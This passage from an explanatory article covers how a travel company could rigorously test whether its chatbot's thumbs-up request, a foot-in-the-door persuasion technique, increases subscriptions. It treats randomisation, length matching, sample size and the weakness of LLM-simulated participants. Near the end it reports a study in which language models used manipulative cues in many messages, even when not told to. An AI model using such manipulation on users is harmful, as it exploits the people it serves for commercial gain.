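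However, none of these experiments isolates a principle, because a prompt that names a strategy still leaves the model free to add facts, compliments or anything else. Questionnaires don't solve this problem. Hackenburg and Wagner's team compared an AI with professional canvassers raising money for Save the Children, and participants rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms they were asked about, including commitment escalation. The team notes that people who feel convinced may simply give high ratings to everything.

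### A test of the thumbs-up

Suppose the travel company wants to know whether asking for a thumbs-up sells subscriptions. When a user's plan is ready, the software could randomly show it with or without the request. Both groups would get the same subscription offer.

The software should assign each user to a group, rather than each conversation, so that nobody ends up in both groups on a second visit. It should make the assignment only once the plan is ready. Everyone gets the same treatment until then, so leaving out people who quit earlier doesn't bias the comparison. Anyone who quits after seeing the request counts as not subscribing.

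Every user has to see the same wording of the offer. If the model writes a new offer each time, it may use a warmer tone or mention more benefits after a user has tapped the thumbs-up, and the comparison would then measure the effect of the wording as well as the effect of the tap.

A company that wants its model to write freely can at least keep the average length the same in both groups. Telling a model how many words to write isn't enough, as Hackenburg and Wagner's team found when they tried to match the length of human messages. They solved this by setting a new target every day:

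target = (E - pM) / (1 - p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the sample already collected. If the intended average is 50 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the target for the rest is (50 - 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or about 43 words. This controls length but not content, so the company should also count the claims in each group's offers.

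Some users may subscribe because tapping the thumbs-up kept them in the conversation a little longer, not because they had granted a request. To check this, a third group could get a button that opens the plan on a map. These users would also see an extra message and could tap the button, but doing so wouldn't grant the chatbot a request. If the map button led to as many subscriptions as the thumbs-up, foot-in-the-door would be a poor explanation.

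Users who ignore the thumbs-up must stay in their group, because dropping them would bring back the bias in the banking experiment. The company should count payments, minus refunds and early cancellations, rather than each "yes" in the chat.

It should also check again months later. In the comparison with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The charity still had the money from the first donation, but a subscription business depends on renewals. If users who bought because of the thumbs-up cancel more often than others, the first month's sales will overstate what the technique is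 worth.

### How many people the test needs

The size of the test depends on the smallest effect the company wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 - p) / d²

where d is the difference between the two compliance rates and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Since r = d / (2 × √(p(1 - p))), d² equals 4r² × p(1 - p). Substituting this gives

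n = 3.92 / r²

| Effect to detect | r | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Door-in-the-face, saying yes | .14 | 200 |
| Door-in-the-face, following through | .08 | about 610 |
| Subscriptions rise from 2% to 3% | .032 | about 3,800 |
| Subscriptions rise from 2% to 2.4% | .014 | about 21,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If half of users ignore the thumbs-up request, and it has no effect on them, the average effect will be half the effect on the users who tap. The company should therefore calculate how many people the test needs from the average effect it expects across everyone who sees the request.

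A non-significant result doesn't prove that the technique does nothing. If 2% of users subscribe in each of two groups of 3,800, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 points either way. That would rule out the hoped-for rise to 3%, but not a rise to 2.5%, which could still be worth having. The company should fix the number of users in advance, because checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant one makes a false positive much more likely.

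### Simulated participants

Recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive, so researchers may want to simulate participants with language models instead. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an agent on Llama-3-70B with simulated emotions and personality, and routines for self-reflection and imagining future events. They had 36 agents play housewives in Freedman and Fraser's household-search experiment.

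| First contact | Women in 1966 | Full agent | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the soap questions | 52.8% | 55.6% | 8.3% |
| Agreed to answer but heard no questions | 33.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |
| Heard about the organisation | 27.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| None | 22.2% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

The technique's effect is the gap between the top and bottom rows, which was 31 points for the women (r of about .32) and 50 for the agents (r of about .54). Dong and colleagues call the full agent's results very close to the human ones, which is true of the top row but not of this gap. A designer who relied on the simulation would expect a much larger effect than the original experiment found, and later researchers have found even smaller effects than that experiment did.

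Llama-3-70B's training data may also have included descriptions of the 1966 experiment, which is a standard example in psychology textbooks and on many websites. Recall can't fully explain the result, because the plain agent ran on the same model and hardly ever agreed to the search. But the additions that raised compliance included a routine for reflecting on self-image, which is close to what self-perception theory says people do. The agent's compliance is weak evidence that people work the same way, because the agent was set up to follow the theory.

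Dong and colleagues tested five versions of the agent in their simulated experiments and already knew the human results. When all five failed to reproduce Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the $1 and $20 payments, the researchers changed the prompts to tell the agents that an activity is worth doing only if it is meaningful or pays enough, and the results moved closer to the human ones. Nobody can make such corrections for a new technique, because there are no human results to compare against. Matching a famous experiment also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. When Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household search with real people in 2013, a first request made no significant difference, so an agent that reproduces the 1966 figures would have predicted that result badly.

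Their door-in-the-face simulation used only the 29 agents that had refused the smaller request in all ten earlier trials. After refusing a larger request, 17 of them (59%) agreed to the smaller one. That is a large change, but the simulation had no control group of similar agents that received only the smaller request again. Because it selected only firm refusers, the 59% also can't be compared with the rate in a human experiment.

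Simulated users can even distort measurements of how often a model uses manipulative techniques. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with language models in conversations about public policy, the share of messages with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was instructed to use them, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it wasn't. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. An auditor who used only simulated users could therefore report more than twice the rate that real users would encounter.

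Language models respond to Cialdini's principles, but this does not make them valid stand-ins for people. A better check would be to have the agents predict the results of several human experiments before anyone publishes them, and to compare both the size and direction of each effect. Until agents pass such a check, the travel company can use them to test whether its software shows the thumbs-up at the right moment, but not whether the thumbs-up sells subscriptions.
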